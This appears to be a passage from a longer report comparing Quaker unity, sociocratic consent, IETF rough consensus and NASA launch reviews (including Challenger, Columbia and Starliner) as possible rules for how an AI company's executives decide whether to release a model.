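Quakers, formally the Religious Society of Friends, are a religious group founded in England in the mid-seventeenth century. They have made decisions without voting for more than 300 years, on everything from budgets to public statements about war. Members belong to a local meeting, which usually does its business once a month, and the local meetings of a region or country form a yearly meeting. Each yearly meeting has a book of discipline, more a guide to good practice than a set of binding rules. Like executives, Quakers who disagree have to keep working together, but no one at a Quaker meeting is another member's boss.

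### From silence to a written minute

Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Discernment, Clearness and Decision Making*, part of its book of discipline, explains the method. A committee often "seasons" a question first by collecting background information, gathering the people it affects or drafting a proposal. The clerk, who runs the meeting, sends out the papers in advance. The meeting begins in silence, like Quaker worship, because members are trying to find out what God wants the group to do. Anyone who wants to speak waits for the clerk to call on them.

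Britain Yearly Meeting's *General counsel on church affairs* asks members to speak briefly, not to repeat themselves, and to address the whole meeting instead of answering one person. A pause after each contribution gives people time to consider it. Early remarks are often exploratory, and Michael Sheeran, a Jesuit priest who studied the Philadelphia Quakers in the 1970s, several times mistook such a remark for a serious objection.

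When the clerk thinks the group has reached a decision, the clerk states it as the "sense of the meeting". Members can suggest changes, and the clerk then asks whether they can unite with it. If they can, the meeting records the decision in a minute, which someone reads back for approval. If the wording is difficult, everyone else may wait in silence while the clerk writes. Under Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Extracts from Faith and Practice*, a meeting may approve its minutes at a later session, but people who missed the discussion should not take part.

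Approving the written decision during the meeting would help an AI company too. If five executives agree to "a limited release after more testing", the head of product and the head of safety testing may leave with different ideas of what that means. They would discover the disagreement sooner if someone had to read out a decision that specified the number of customers and the test that must come first.

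### What a member who disagrees can do

Philadelphia's guidance gives a dissenter three options. The first is to state the concern and withdraw the objection, leaving the concern with the meeting. The second is to stand aside, letting the decision go ahead without agreeing with it. Members who stand aside explain their reasons, may have their names recorded in the minutes, and must support the decision afterward. The third is to say that they can neither unite with the decision nor stand aside. The meeting may then postpone the matter, drop it, or go ahead anyway, usually after a long effort to reach agreement. Gwynedd Meeting, a local meeting, reserves going ahead for "the rarest of occasions", but holds that the authority to act belongs to the group, not the individual.

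Quakers call this unity, and distinguish it from unanimity. Britain Yearly Meeting avoids votes because it believes they emphasise divisions. In the imagined company, no particular number of supporters would settle the matter, so three out of five would not be enough to release the model. The head of security could stand aside. The head of safety testing could delay the release for a long time but, unlike someone with a veto, could not be sure of stopping it. Consent is the closest of the four rules, but in a Quaker meeting the group, guided by the clerk, judges when it has done enough to answer an objection.

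Sheeran's *Beyond Majority Rule* (1983) reports that the most common form of dissent in Quaker meetings is "I disagree but do not wish to stand in the way". Such dissenters keep their integrity, since they never endorsed the decision. They also feel partly responsible for making it work, because they could have delayed it. Some members criticise a proposal especially harshly because they know they can withdraw their opposition before the meeting ends.

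Standing aside is riskier in a launch decision than in a Quaker meeting. If the head of safety testing stands aside, the model is released just as if they had approved it, and the person most worried about it now has a duty to support the launch. A company that borrowed the practice would do better to drop that duty and let anyone who stands aside name the warning signs that would reopen the decision.

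### How much power the clerk has

The clerk's formal role is to serve the meeting. Clerks are supposed to keep their opinions to themselves, and should hand over to someone else if they are deeply involved in a decision. The meeting, not the clerk, decides whether a minute is right. But the clerk prepares the agenda, calls on speakers and chooses when to propose a decision. Because no votes are counted, the clerk also has to judge how much each remark matters, and Britain Yearly Meeting advises clerks that some people's silence may be more significant than other people's speech. *Spiritual Discernment, the Incorporated Organization, and Corporate Law* (Burton and Bainbridge, 2019) states that the clerk may ultimately disregard an attempt to block a decision.

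Sheeran describes a clerk stretching this power in 1975, when several hundred members of Philadelphia Yearly Meeting were discussing its budget. One local meeting objected to the budget's focus on social work in the city, and said it would have to dismiss its only full-time employee to pay its share. Most speakers disagreed. As it grew late, the clerk announced that the budget had passed and that a later meeting would discuss how to divide the cost. Someone called out that a number of people did not approve. The clerk replied that the only major dispute was over sharing the cost, but the objectors also disliked what the money was for.

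Experienced members told Sheeran that the clerk had read the general mood correctly but had moved too fast. The objectors had mostly wanted to make a point and would probably have stood aside if the clerk had paused. Some later said they were content with the outcome. But the clerk had taken away their chance to withdraw gracefully, which left people more divided.

The same thing can happen outside religion. Karpowitz and Mansbridge's *Disagreement and Consensus* describes how the leaders of a planning group in Princeton, New Jersey, declared that there was "community consensus" even though residents had packed a council meeting in August 2002 and spent hours complaining about the plan and the process. A vote would have produced a count for both sides to argue about.

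The chief executive is the obvious person to chair an AI company's launch meeting. If the chief executive also announces the sense of the meeting, the company in effect has a single-executive rule. That rule is less visible than OpenAI's because the minutes will record a group decision. To use the Quaker method seriously, a company would need a clerk who had no stake in the launch and whom the chief executive could not dismiss.

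### What observers have seen

Sheeran interviewed about 150 members of Philadelphia Yearly Meeting and watched its meetings over two years. Sheeran attended about ten local meetings, according to a review on the blog Quaker Ranter. Sheeran wanted a working example of group decision-making through prayer because Catholic groups that had tried it kept running into mistrust and self-interest.

Sheeran repeatedly saw Quakers look for an option better than either side's opening position. In 1967, after a visitor's plea to end the Vietnam War, someone defaced a meeting house near Philadelphia. Many members wanted newspaper publicity, but one strongly opposed it. After several long silences, the objector suggested using the press to invite local churches to help repaint the building, and everyone agreed. If the meeting had decided by majority vote, it would probably have sought publicity without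 inviting the churches.

Other discussions ended less well. One local meeting spent three sessions on whether to put a photograph of an anti-war vigil in the newspaper, then settled on a weaker version mainly to avoid offending people. The member who described this told Sheeran that pressure on dissenters is usually very strong. Members also enforce the calm style of discussion. When someone makes an overheated speech, later speakers ignore it, and others may complain about it over coffee. The same custom helps shy members, because a respected colleague will often take up a point they made badly.

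For *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge studied two secular groups, a Vermont town with 350 adult residents and a crisis centre run by its 41 paid employees on very equal terms. She interviewed more than a hundred of their members and concluded that consensus suits groups whose members mostly want the same thing. When interests conflict, groups used to consensus find it hard to admit this, and either keep things as they are or quietly force the minority to go along. A later paper, *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, recommends using discussion to bring such conflicts into the open, then settling them by negotiation or a vote.

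This evidence is mostly ethnographic and historical. Neither Sheeran nor Mansbridge had a comparison group that faced the same decisions under another rule. Neither could measure how often a group was wrong, so their work can't provide error rates to compare with those calculated for the five reviewers. Mansbridge deliberately looked for the most successful participatory democracies available, and Sheeran mainly interviewed people who had stayed in the organisation. Their work does show how groups reach agreement and how a clerk or a social norm can distort it.

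### Slavery among the Philadelphia Quakers

The best-known test of the method lasted 88 years. In 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest against slavery that appealed to the golden rule. Their monthly meeting found the question too weighty to decide and sent it to the regional quarterly meeting, which passed it on to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting, many of whose leading members owned slaves, declined to judge the question because it affected so many other places.

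The yearly meeting then moved in small steps. In 1696 it advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves. In 1716 it advised them not to buy newly imported ones, but called this a caution, not a censure. At the 1738 meeting, Benjamin Lay, an opponent of slavery, ran a sword through a hollow book containing red juice, spattering the people nearby. Members carried Lay out. A group that expects calm speech can be slow to listen to someone who is angry, even when that person is right.

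John Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, described the decisive meeting of 1758 in his journal. Nobody openly defended slavery, but some members feared upsetting their fellow Quakers. They argued that if everyone waited patiently, God might open a way to free the slaves. Woolman answered that they could no longer delay out of regard for some people's private interests. The meeting decided that members who bought or sold slaves could not take part in its business meetings. It also appointed a committee, including Woolman, to visit slaveholders and urge them to free the people they held. In 1776 it told local meetings to expel any member who refused to free their slaves.

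For all those years the default favoured the slaveholders, because without unity members could go on owning slaves. The people harmed by the delay had no place in the meeting. Those who wanted to wait in 1758 could also appeal to the principle, still taught by Quakers, of waiting when in doubt. Waiting can prevent a new harm, but here it let an existing one continue, as it would with a dangerous model already in use.

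Majority rule might not have ended slaveholding much sooner, though. With so many slaveholders among the leaders, opponents of slavery would probably have lost a vote in 1688 too. Waiting for unity delayed a ban only while most members wanted one and a minority resisted, and nobody knows how long that lasted because nobody counted how many members were on each side. The method can also be quick. British Quakers moved rapidly from controversy to approving same-sex marriages at a national gathering in 2009, before such marriages were legal in the United Kingdom, according to *Can We Take the Religion out of Religious Decision-Making* (Muers and Burton, 2018).

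Defenders of the method reply that the Quakers' decision held. The yearly meeting never reversed the ban, and most slaveholding members complied. A narrow majority acting decades earlier might have split the organisation and left the slaveholders free to continue outside it. This argument is serious, but the decision also lasted because the 1758 rule had removed some likely objectors from the business meetings and the 1776 rule expelled those who still refused. Pennsylvania's legislature passed a gradual abolition law in 1780 by 34 votes to 21, and that law also lasted. The durability of the Quaker decision also did not help the people who had died in slavery between 1688 and 1776.

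### The method's conditions and a model launch

Quakers themselves doubt that the method works everywhere. It relies on a shared belief, trained habits, enough time, and not too much money at stake. A model launch meets some of these conditions better than others.

Quakers believe they are looking for God's will, which gives them a standard beyond agreement. Muers and Burton argue that secular groups need something similar, because a decision that everybody likes is not necessarily a good one. Detailed agreement on doctrine seems less important. Philadelphia's members held very different views of God, and Sheeran concluded that what mattered was whether they had personally experienced divine guidance in a meeting. An AI company's shared standard could be whether a model is safe enough, as defined by a safety framework. That would work as long as all five executives were really trying to answer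 that question. If the head of product is mainly trying to beat a competitor, the group has the kind of conflict that Mansbridge would settle by bargaining or voting.

The habits seem easier to transfer than the belief. Faculty at Swarthmore College, most of them not Quakers, used a similar process successfully. One of Sheeran's interviewees preferred working at the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker charity with mostly non-Quaker staff, to working in a local meeting. The charity's staff knew one another well enough to take odd ideas seriously, whereas a controversy at the local meeting drew in members who had never worshipped there. Muers and Burton also mention the Green Party, the Scottish Legal Aid Board and Scott Bader, a British chemical company whose constitution refers to deciding by unity, but their paper is conceptual and assumes for the sake of argument that reports of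 success are accurate. Sociocracy, a system of company governance with Quaker roots, is a more formal attempt to transfer the habits. An executive team that meets every week could learn to pause, listen and agree on a text, but it would have to practise on smaller decisions before a disputed launch.

A launch date conflicts with the method. *Decision making*, Quakers Aotearoa's guidance for New Zealand, describes waiting for unity as essential even when business is urgent. One American meeting took six months to agree on enlarging a burial ground, and the 1975 budget shows that even a late hour can lead a clerk to cut corners. The imagined company has nine days. If it is willing to move the date, a lack of unity delays the release, which is the cautious result. If the date is fixed, the clerk will be under pressure to find agreement on the ninth day. The method is least suitable for an emergency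 involving a model already in use, unless the company pauses the model before starting the discussion.

Even Quakers find decisions about money difficult. A director of the American Friends Service Committee told Sheeran that its decision to send penicillin to North Vietnam was a good example of the method, although it broke federal law and risked the charity's tax exemption. Decisions about property, budgets and graveyards were harder. A model launch can be worth far more than any of these, including to the executives who decide on it.

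Company law adds some obstacles. Burton and Bainbridge found that under the standard articles for a British private company, directors can decide without a vote if they all indicate a common view, but one director cannot block a majority unless the company changes its articles. Shareholders must vote on resolutions unless they all agree. Burton and Bainbridge also advise against copying the Quaker habit of leaving individual contributions out of the minutes, since directors may need to prove that each of them acted with care. After a bad launch, investigators would also need to know who had warned of what.

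Outside investors can also end the arrangement. Many Quaker family firms became limited companies in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to raise money for expansion. They then had to answer to shareholders who often cared more about profit. At the chocolate maker Cadbury, the Quakers eventually lost control of the business they had created.

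## Consent in sociocratic companies and internet standards bodies

The Cadburys are also part of the history of sociocracy, which turns some Quaker habits into formal rules for running an organisation. Beatrice Cadbury and her husband Kees Boeke, a Dutch educator and peace activist, ran a residential school in the Netherlands. According to Sociocracy.info's *First Implementation of Sociocracy*, the school had about 400 students, teachers and other staff by 1945, and they took no action until everyone consented. When the German occupiers arrested Boeke during the war for hiding Jews, he was carrying a draft called "No Dictatorship". It became the essay *Sociocracy* (Boeke, 1945), a plan for democracy without majority rule.

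Gerard Endenburg, a former pupil, wanted to run an electrical company in the same spirit. In 1970 he cut the firm, Endenburg Elektrotechniek, from 160 employees to 100 so that it could serve as a laboratory, according to Sociocracy.info's *Gerard Endenburg*. He chose consent as the rule for making policy.

### A consent round, step by step

Sociocrats call a group that makes policy for its own area a circle. If the five people in the imagined AI company were a circle, the chief executive might begin by proposing to release the model in nine days. The others would first ask questions, only to make sure they understood the proposal. *Consent Decision-Making*, part of a guide to a newer variant of the method called Sociocracy 3.0, recommends asking what a phrase means and avoiding questions that begin with "why". The head of security could ask how many customers would get the model, but not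 yet why the date matters so much.

Each member then gives a short reaction, and the facilitator asks everyone in turn whether they object. The head of safety testing objects that nobody has repeated the pathogen trial. The circle might amend the proposal to give 300 vetted customers the model while a second team repeats the trial, and to hold the wider release until the results are in. The facilitator reads out the amended proposal and asks everyone again. The head of product may now object, perhaps because the company has already signed a contract with a customer outside the 300, and the circle has to amend the proposal again.

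Sociocratic companies set policy by consent and leave daily work to managers who act within that policy. A model launch could count as either policy or daily work. If the chief executive can call it daily work, the head of safety testing gets no chance to object, so the company would have to agree beforehand that launches need consent.

### Linked circles at Endenburg's company

Van Vliet's *Sociocratie* (1998) describes how Endenburg's company connected its circles. Each of the six departments had its own circle. Above them was a company circle with the directors, the department heads and two delegates from each department. The top circle, which acted as the supervisory board, consisted of the directors, outside experts and two delegates from the company circle. Because each department sent delegates as well as its manager to the company circle, a manager who wanted to keep quiet about a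 problem couldn't stop the delegates from raising it.

In an AI company, the safety testers could send a colleague to the launch meeting along with their manager. That colleague could withhold consent even if the manager gave in. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about security before the summer's incidents had no such power.

Teachers of sociocracy like to illustrate the links with a story from 1976, when Japanese competition badly hurt the Dutch shipping industry. Sociocracy For All's *Gerard Endenburg* calls this crisis the method's first real test. In the usual version, the company planned layoffs, but a worker objected and suggested that the idle staff look for new customers first. The higher circles consented, and the company found enough work to keep them. The story shows what an objection can do, but it comes mainly from people who promote the method, so it is weak evidence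 of how well the method works.

Van Vliet, an official at the Dutch ministry of social affairs, gives a better documented case. Endenburg wanted to hand over the company after 30 years, and in 1994 it began looking for a new director. Advertisements, a recruitment agency and a headhunter produced nobody suitable. The top circle and the company circle then met jointly to consider the head of administration and personnel for the job. This person was a capable manager but lacked the technical and commercial background they had asked for, so the proposal included hiring a deputy director with that background.

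After a frank discussion, in which the candidate took part, two members who were not managers still withheld consent, but they did not object to having the candidate tested at an assessment centre. At a second joint meeting, the members heard the results and, after another long discussion, consented to the appointment with a two-year transition. The candidate officially became director in November 1997.

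Under majority rule, the others could have outvoted the two doubters, who instead got the company to collect more evidence, as the head of safety testing wants to do with the pathogen trial. But the company could wait because Endenburg was still in charge. Van Vliet concludes that sociocracy improves decisions, though nobody can tell whether an ordinary board would have chosen a worse director. The case is more informative about power, because staff delegates could block the appointment of the person who would later be able to dismiss them. A safety officer appointed by the chief executive has no comparable power over that executive.

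### Research by people close to the method

Most academic work on sociocracy concerns learning and participation. Romme and van Witteloostuijn (1999), in *Circular organizing and triple loop learning*, studied one case of what they call the circular organisation. In single-loop learning, people correct mistakes under the existing rules, and in double-loop learning they also change the rules. Triple-loop learning concerns the structures and skills people need to take part in those decisions. Romme and van Witteloostuijn conclude that circular design tends to help with all three. *hierarchy teams self organisation levels of learning circularity domination and accountability* (2019) reposts a summary of another 1999 article by Romme, which discusses circular organising as an alternative to traditional top-down control.

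Endenburg, who invented the method, co-wrote the best-known later paper on it, *Construction Principles and Design Rules in the Case of Circular Design* (Romme and Endenburg, 2006). Research co-written by the inventor is a reasonable way to explain a design but a poor way to find out whether it works better than others. A fair test would compare similar companies under different rules and count their bad decisions, but controlled comparisons of any kind are scarce. The research therefore supports the claim that a company can run on consent for decades, but it offers little evidence about how many wrong releases or wrong holds to expect.

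### What counts as an objection, and who judges it

Villines's *Objections* (2012) reports that Endenburg's company defined an objection as a "well-founded counter-argument". Under the *Foundations Of Sociocracy Training Reference Manual*, an objection must be relevant to the group's shared aims, and the objector must explain it so that everyone affected understands it, even if some disagree. The objection should give a reason why the decision would stop a member from doing their job or supporting those aims. The manual also states explicitly that an objection is not a veto.

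If the launch team's only stated aim is to release a good product on time, an objection about harm to outsiders might not count as relevant. The company could fix this by making public safety one of the team's aims.

The manual's test makes it fairly easy to sustain an objection, since colleagues must understand the objection but need not agree with it. Sociocracy 3.0's *The Principle of Consent* presents consent as a shift of authority from people to sound arguments. But someone still has to judge which arguments are sound, and if the chief executive facilitates the meeting and makes that judgement alone, little authority has shifted.

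A company could accept objections with little support at first and require more as evidence comes in. On the first day, the head of safety testing might only need to point to a result that nobody can explain. Once a larger trial has found no effect, the objector should have to say what that trial could have missed.

### When consent fails

Van Vliet explains that circles can agree, by consent, to decide some matters another way, for example in an emergency. A circle that gets stuck on a policy can normally refer it to the next circle up, but the top circle has none above it.

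The choice of fallback rule affects the whole discussion. Krick (2017) argues in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus* that nobody has a real veto if the group will vote whenever consensus fails. In June 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, threatened to veto the European Council's choice of Commission president. The Council usually decides by consensus, but on this question it could fall back on a qualified majority. It held a vote, and only Cameron and Hungary's Viktor Orbán voted against.

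A fallback that nobody uses doesn't have this effect. Krick notes that World Trade Organization members may formally vote on many matters when consensus fails, but in practice never do. Members can therefore block decisions, though mainly the large trading nations can withstand the pressure of doing so alone.

If the imagined company will take a majority vote on the ninth day, the three supporters of the launch can win by waiting out the discussion. If the model stays unreleased without consent, the head of safety testing can block the launch by continuing to object. A fallback of four votes out of five would give the supporters a reason to keep collecting evidence, because they would need to persuade the head of security.

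### "Safe enough to try"

Teachers of consent often ask whether a proposal is "good enough for now and safe enough to try". The question discourages people from holding out for a perfect plan. It works well for decisions such as a new meeting schedule, which the group can drop after a month if it causes trouble. Even the director's appointment, which was important, was partly a trial because it had a two-year transition.

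A staged release can also be a trial if the company sets an end date and decides in advance what would count as failure. Access should end on that date unless the circle consents to continue, so that a single objection can't keep the model available.

The company also needs less certainty for a trial it can stop early. In the earlier voting model, cutting the relative harm of a wrong release from 100 to 10 lowers the best threshold from four votes to three. But a company shouldn't count on such a large reduction, because some harms happen within days.

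A successful trial can also be misleading. If 1% of customers would misuse the model during a trial, there is still about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that none of 300 customers does. At the same rate, 10,000 of a million users would misuse it. The actual number could be higher, because customers who passed a background check are probably less likely to misuse the model than the public is.

| Step | What the company can take back | What it can learn in time to act |
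|---|---|---|
| Use by some staff | Access, but not what the model has already done in company systems | How the model behaves with people the company can watch |
| A few hundred vetted customers | Access, but not answers already given | Common failures, but probably not rare misuse |
| Hosted public release | Access, but not answers already given | Rarer misuse, if monitoring catches it |
| Published weights | Nothing, once others have copies | How to prepare for the harm, but not how to withdraw the model |

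The "safe enough to try" standard hardly applies to published weights because the company cannot withdraw them. It can first release a hosted version and pay testers to remove the safeguards, as outsiders will probably do with the weights. These trials are useful, but they don't make publication reversible. The circle has to ask whether the model is safe enough to leave with everyone permanently. An objector who can name a serious danger that the tests couldn't rule out should be able to hold up the decision, even without proof that the danger is real.

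### Rough consensus in the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the technical standards for the internet, uses a form of consent in which the chair of a working group judges the objections. Its unofficial motto comes from a 1992 talk in which the engineer Dave Clark rejected kings, presidents and voting in favour of "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a working group must address every technical objection but need not satisfy the objector. The chair can declare rough consensus after judging that the group has truly considered the objection and has good reasons to go ahead anyway.

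The number of supporters doesn't determine whether a group has consensus. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people want to adopt a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the five, the group has no consensus. In another example, half a dozen experts have already answered an objection when the objector recruits a hundred people, many from the same employer, to repeat it. If the chair asks them for new information and gets no reply, the chair can declare consensus despite the hundred objectors. An AI company could use the same principle to stop someone from winning an argument by bringing in more colleagues who agree.

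Resnick also advises chairs to ask whether anyone "can't live with" an option, since asking whether everyone is happy with it invites complaints about taste. A chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to get a first impression. Humming makes it harder to count supporters and opponents, but Resnick warns that people may hum along with the crowd and that the order of the questions can affect the result.

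Resnick would require the group to answer an objection even if the objector gives up out of exhaustion and says "do what you want." The same applies if two people each drop a sound objection in return for the other's support. That would rule out a deal in which the safety team accepts a wider release in exchange for more computing power.

Under this rule, the head of safety testing could hold up the launch until someone answered the point about the pathogen trial. If a second trial found no effect, the chair could let the launch go ahead even if the head of safety testing still objected. The chair would have to explain why, and the objector could appeal. At the IETF, an appeal can go to the area director who oversees the group, then to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. An AI company would also need someone outside the launch team to hear appeals, and would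 have to delay the release until that person ruled.

Under rough consensus, a chief executive who chaired the decision would still have to answer objections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require that of its chief executive. A company could adopt this requirement without giving anyone a veto.

Resnick's account is partly an ideal. It isn't binding, and Resnick admits that many IETF decisions have become hard to distinguish from votes. Older IETF guidelines said that the "dominant view" should generally prevail. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) complained that an earlier draft was changing the IETF's practice, not just clarifying it. Engineers also have an advantage over a launch committee because they can often build a disputed design and see if it works, and nobody has to adopt the standard they write.

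### When silence passes for agreement

The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino studies groups that decide without asking each member for a view. After discussion, a person with some authority, often the chair, states what seems to be the conclusion. If a few people approve and the rest say nothing, the group has decided. If anyone objects, even discreetly, the discussion continues until someone makes a proposal that nobody contests. Urfalino calls this decision by apparent consensus or non-opposition.

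People can use this rule without realising it. In *Comment s'arrêtent les décisions collectives*, an interview by Novak, Urfalino recalls that the political scientists Steiner and Dorff followed a party in a Swiss canton for a year. About a third of the roughly 200 decisions they observed fitted none of the categories they had prepared, and many of these turned out to have been made by this rule. Urfalino found the same practice in the French commission that assessed new medicines, whose members thought of their method as unanimity from 1978 until about 2000.

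Silence can mean several things, though. Members may agree, may have reservations they don't think worth raising, or may be leaving the matter to someone who knows more. They may also disagree but have no argument the others would accept. The head of safety testing would be in that position if the pathogen result had been clean but the tests still seemed to be missing something.

Some of the French experts thought it right that a specialist in the disease should have more influence than they did. That makes sense if the specialist is right more often, but the silence of ten colleagues who defer to the specialist adds no independent evidence. *The Rule of Non-Opposition*, Urfalino's article on the method, says the method suits groups that want to decide without dividing. A launch committee that wants this might avoid disagreement it needs to hear.

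Krick explains why people who disagree often keep quiet. Objecting becomes harder as agreement builds, and colleagues may resent a last-minute objection. In expert committees, an objection has no effect unless the other members recognise the argument as valid. Ministers in the Council of the European Union sometimes consent silently because voters might criticise them for opposing a measure and losing.

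In the United States, the FDA's advisory committees on medicines instead vote in public. *The Optimal Rule of Decision-making for Areopagus* (Urfalino, 2008) compares them with the French committees. A vote records how many experts had doubts, which a chair's summary can hide. Asking everyone in turn, as sociocratic companies do, reveals some of these doubts without a vote, but only if it is easy to answer with something other than "no objection". The facilitator could ask each person for their main remaining worry and write it down, even when it doesn't block the release.

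Some discussions end without even a summary from the chair. Urfalino describes research by Mathieu Brier on France's New Anticapitalist Party, whose members debated each proposal for a fixed time and then moved on without a decision. People who thought their idea had gained some support carried it out unless someone stopped them.

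## Launch decisions in spaceflight

Shortly before a launch, NASA polls the stations in the control centre one at a time, much as a sociocratic circle questions its members, and each station answers "go" or "no-go". Rosenbacke and colleagues present this poll as a model for AI companies, citing the memoir of Gene Kranz, an Apollo flight director. They write that nobody has to win the argument because "one no is enough". They offer the comparison as an illustration, not as evidence that the practice would work for AI. Their description fits the end of a countdown fairly well, but NASA decides whether a risk is acceptable at an earlier meeting, where the person in charge can overrule one or two people who say "no".

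### The readiness review and the countdown poll

The earlier meeting is the flight readiness review, usually held a week or more before launch. Top managers and engineers set the launch date, check whether the equipment and procedures are ready, and assess the mission's risks, according to the trade publication SpaceNews. For crewed missions, the agency's administrator and centre directors routinely take part. People also present any formal dissents at this review, and the agency reconciles them there (NASA, 2024).

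The reviewers have to judge how much risk is acceptable, and sensible people can disagree about that after reading the same data. If the reviewers disagree, the chair or the administrator decides, so the review is closest to a single-executive rule with a lot of advice.

In the countdown poll, each station reports only whether its own system is within limits that engineers have already written down for things like wind and fuel pressure. If a pressure is too high, the station reports "no-go" and the count stops until the team fixes the problem or a manager with the authority waives the limit. Nobody has to debate during the countdown whether the limit matters, because the team settled that months earlier. A hold is also a fairly small setback, since the rocket is still on the ground and the team can often try again within days.

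The imagined AI company could hold a similar poll an hour before its launch. The head of security would confirm that the monitoring works, and the head of safety testing would confirm that the model going live is the version the testers examined. Either could stop the launch. But a poll couldn't settle the dispute about the pathogen trial unless the company had agreed beforehand how much help to novices is too much.

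### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol built the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, whose segments were sealed with rubber rings. The engineers feared that the cold would make the rings too stiff to seal properly. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was below freezing. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the evening in its 1986 report.

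In a conference call, NASA's booster managers attacked Thiokol's recommendation against launching. The evidence was mixed, since hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F. NASA had no written temperature limit for the seals, and the manager of the booster project complained that Thiokol was trying to create one on the eve of a launch. Another NASA manager was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and anyone who wanted to launch had to persuade it to change its recommendation.

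Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers repeated their case until they saw it was having no effect. A senior vice-president then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers agreed to recommend the launch, without giving the other engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

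Two of the Thiokol participants testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. The engineers had to prove that evening that the equipment was unsafe, whereas a contractor normally had to show that it was safe to fly. They couldn't, because the evidence was incomplete, which would normally have been a reason to wait.

These standards differ greatly. In the earlier voting model, if a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, the company should release a model only when the chance that it is unsafe is below about 1%. If doubters instead have to convince colleagues that there is at least a 95% chance the model is unsafe, the company would release every model whose chance of being unsafe is between 1% and 95%, all of which it would hold under the first standard. The pathogen result probably falls in that range, as would most seriously disputed results.

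The Thiokol engineers also had a better case than the one they presented. The commission found that the people on the call had looked for a link between temperature and seal damage only among flights with damaged seals. Across all flights, seals were damaged on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer and on every colder launch. People preparing an objection in a few hours can easily miss a comparison like that.

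The next morning's countdown could not correct the mistake made the evening before, because every station could honestly answer "go" about its own system. According to the commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected.

### A second chain of command after Columbia

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Engineers had wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that they had again been expected to prove that the situation was unsafe. The board recommended a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, that would be responsible for the technical requirements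 and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

At NASA, programme managers manage budgets and schedules, while engineering, safety and medical officers set the technical standards and report through their own chains of command. Under NASA's programme management rules, a manager who wants to accept a remaining safety risk needs the responsible officers to agree. If the risk is to human life, the people taking it, or their representatives, must also consent, which brings the rule close to unanimity.

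If an officer refuses, the officer and the manager take the dispute to their superiors, who try to settle it at each level in turn. The final appeal is to the administrator's office. Other employees can also file a formal dissent, which goes to higher management with both sides' arguments. Someone who disagrees less strongly can say so and still support the decision.

A technical authority's veto can therefore be overridden. It is still stronger than the veto of a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss, because the manager who wants to launch isn't the technical authority's boss. But the manager and the technical authority ultimately report to the same person. The rules also let a manager proceed at risk during an appeal if that seems best for the programme. An AI company copying the system would have to drop that exception for steps it can't reverse, such as publishing a model's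 weights.

### Two objections to launching Discovery

In June 2006, NASA was preparing STS-121, the second shuttle flight since the Columbia accident. Foam could still break off the ice/frost ramps that covered brackets on Discovery's fuel tank. At a two-day readiness review, Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted against launching until engineers had redesigned the ramps. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch anyway.

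Griffin disagreed that the foam was a "probable/catastrophic" threat, according to *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006). He also argued that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into the last years before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, and that a rushed schedule would create its own risks. *NASA Chief*, a news report from the day before the first launch attempt, quotes him as telling reporters, "We are playing the odds."

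The two "no" votes at the review did not stop the launch, even though they came from the officials best placed to judge. But their disagreement was milder than the votes suggest. In a joint statement released by NASA (2006), O'Connor and Scolese said they still wanted the redesign done before launch but believed the crew could return safely. Scolese explained in *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts* that the risk was to the vehicle, because the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if Discovery was too badly damaged to bring them home. Neither official opposed the decision once Griffin had made it. We can't tell from this case what would have happened if they had expected the crew to die.

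Their objection was also passed on much better than the Thiokol engineers' had been. It reached Griffin, who was making the decision, in its original form and with their names attached, and he had to answer it in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues want roughly the same from a named decision owner.

Discovery took off on 4 July, after delays for weather, and landed safely 13 days later. This is only weak evidence that Griffin was right. A safe landing was 99% likely if the risk of losing the shuttle was 1 in 100 and still 90% likely if the risk was 1 in 10, so the flight would probably have ended safely even if Griffin had accepted the higher risk by mistake. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the flight should afterward think the lower one only 1.1 times as likely as the higher one.

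### Bringing Starliner home empty

In June 2024 Boeing's new Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach. The crew got four working again and docked. NASA then spent more than two months deciding whether they should return in Starliner or wait for a SpaceX Dragon capsule.

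On 24 August NASA chose to bring Starliner back empty. Ken Bowersox, who chaired the review, said that every organisation polled had favoured this, according to Wccftech's *NASA Will Bring Boeing’s Crew Home On SpaceX’s Ship*. But SpaceNews reported that Bowersox and Steve Stich, the manager of NASA's commercial crew programme, described the decision as very close. A unanimous poll may therefore not show how close the participants came to the opposite decision.

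Early assessments of the process were favourable. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, had observed the readiness reviews. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised NASA for presuming risk and requiring proof of safety instead of making dissenters prove danger. The panel also thought the technical authorities had an appropriate voice.

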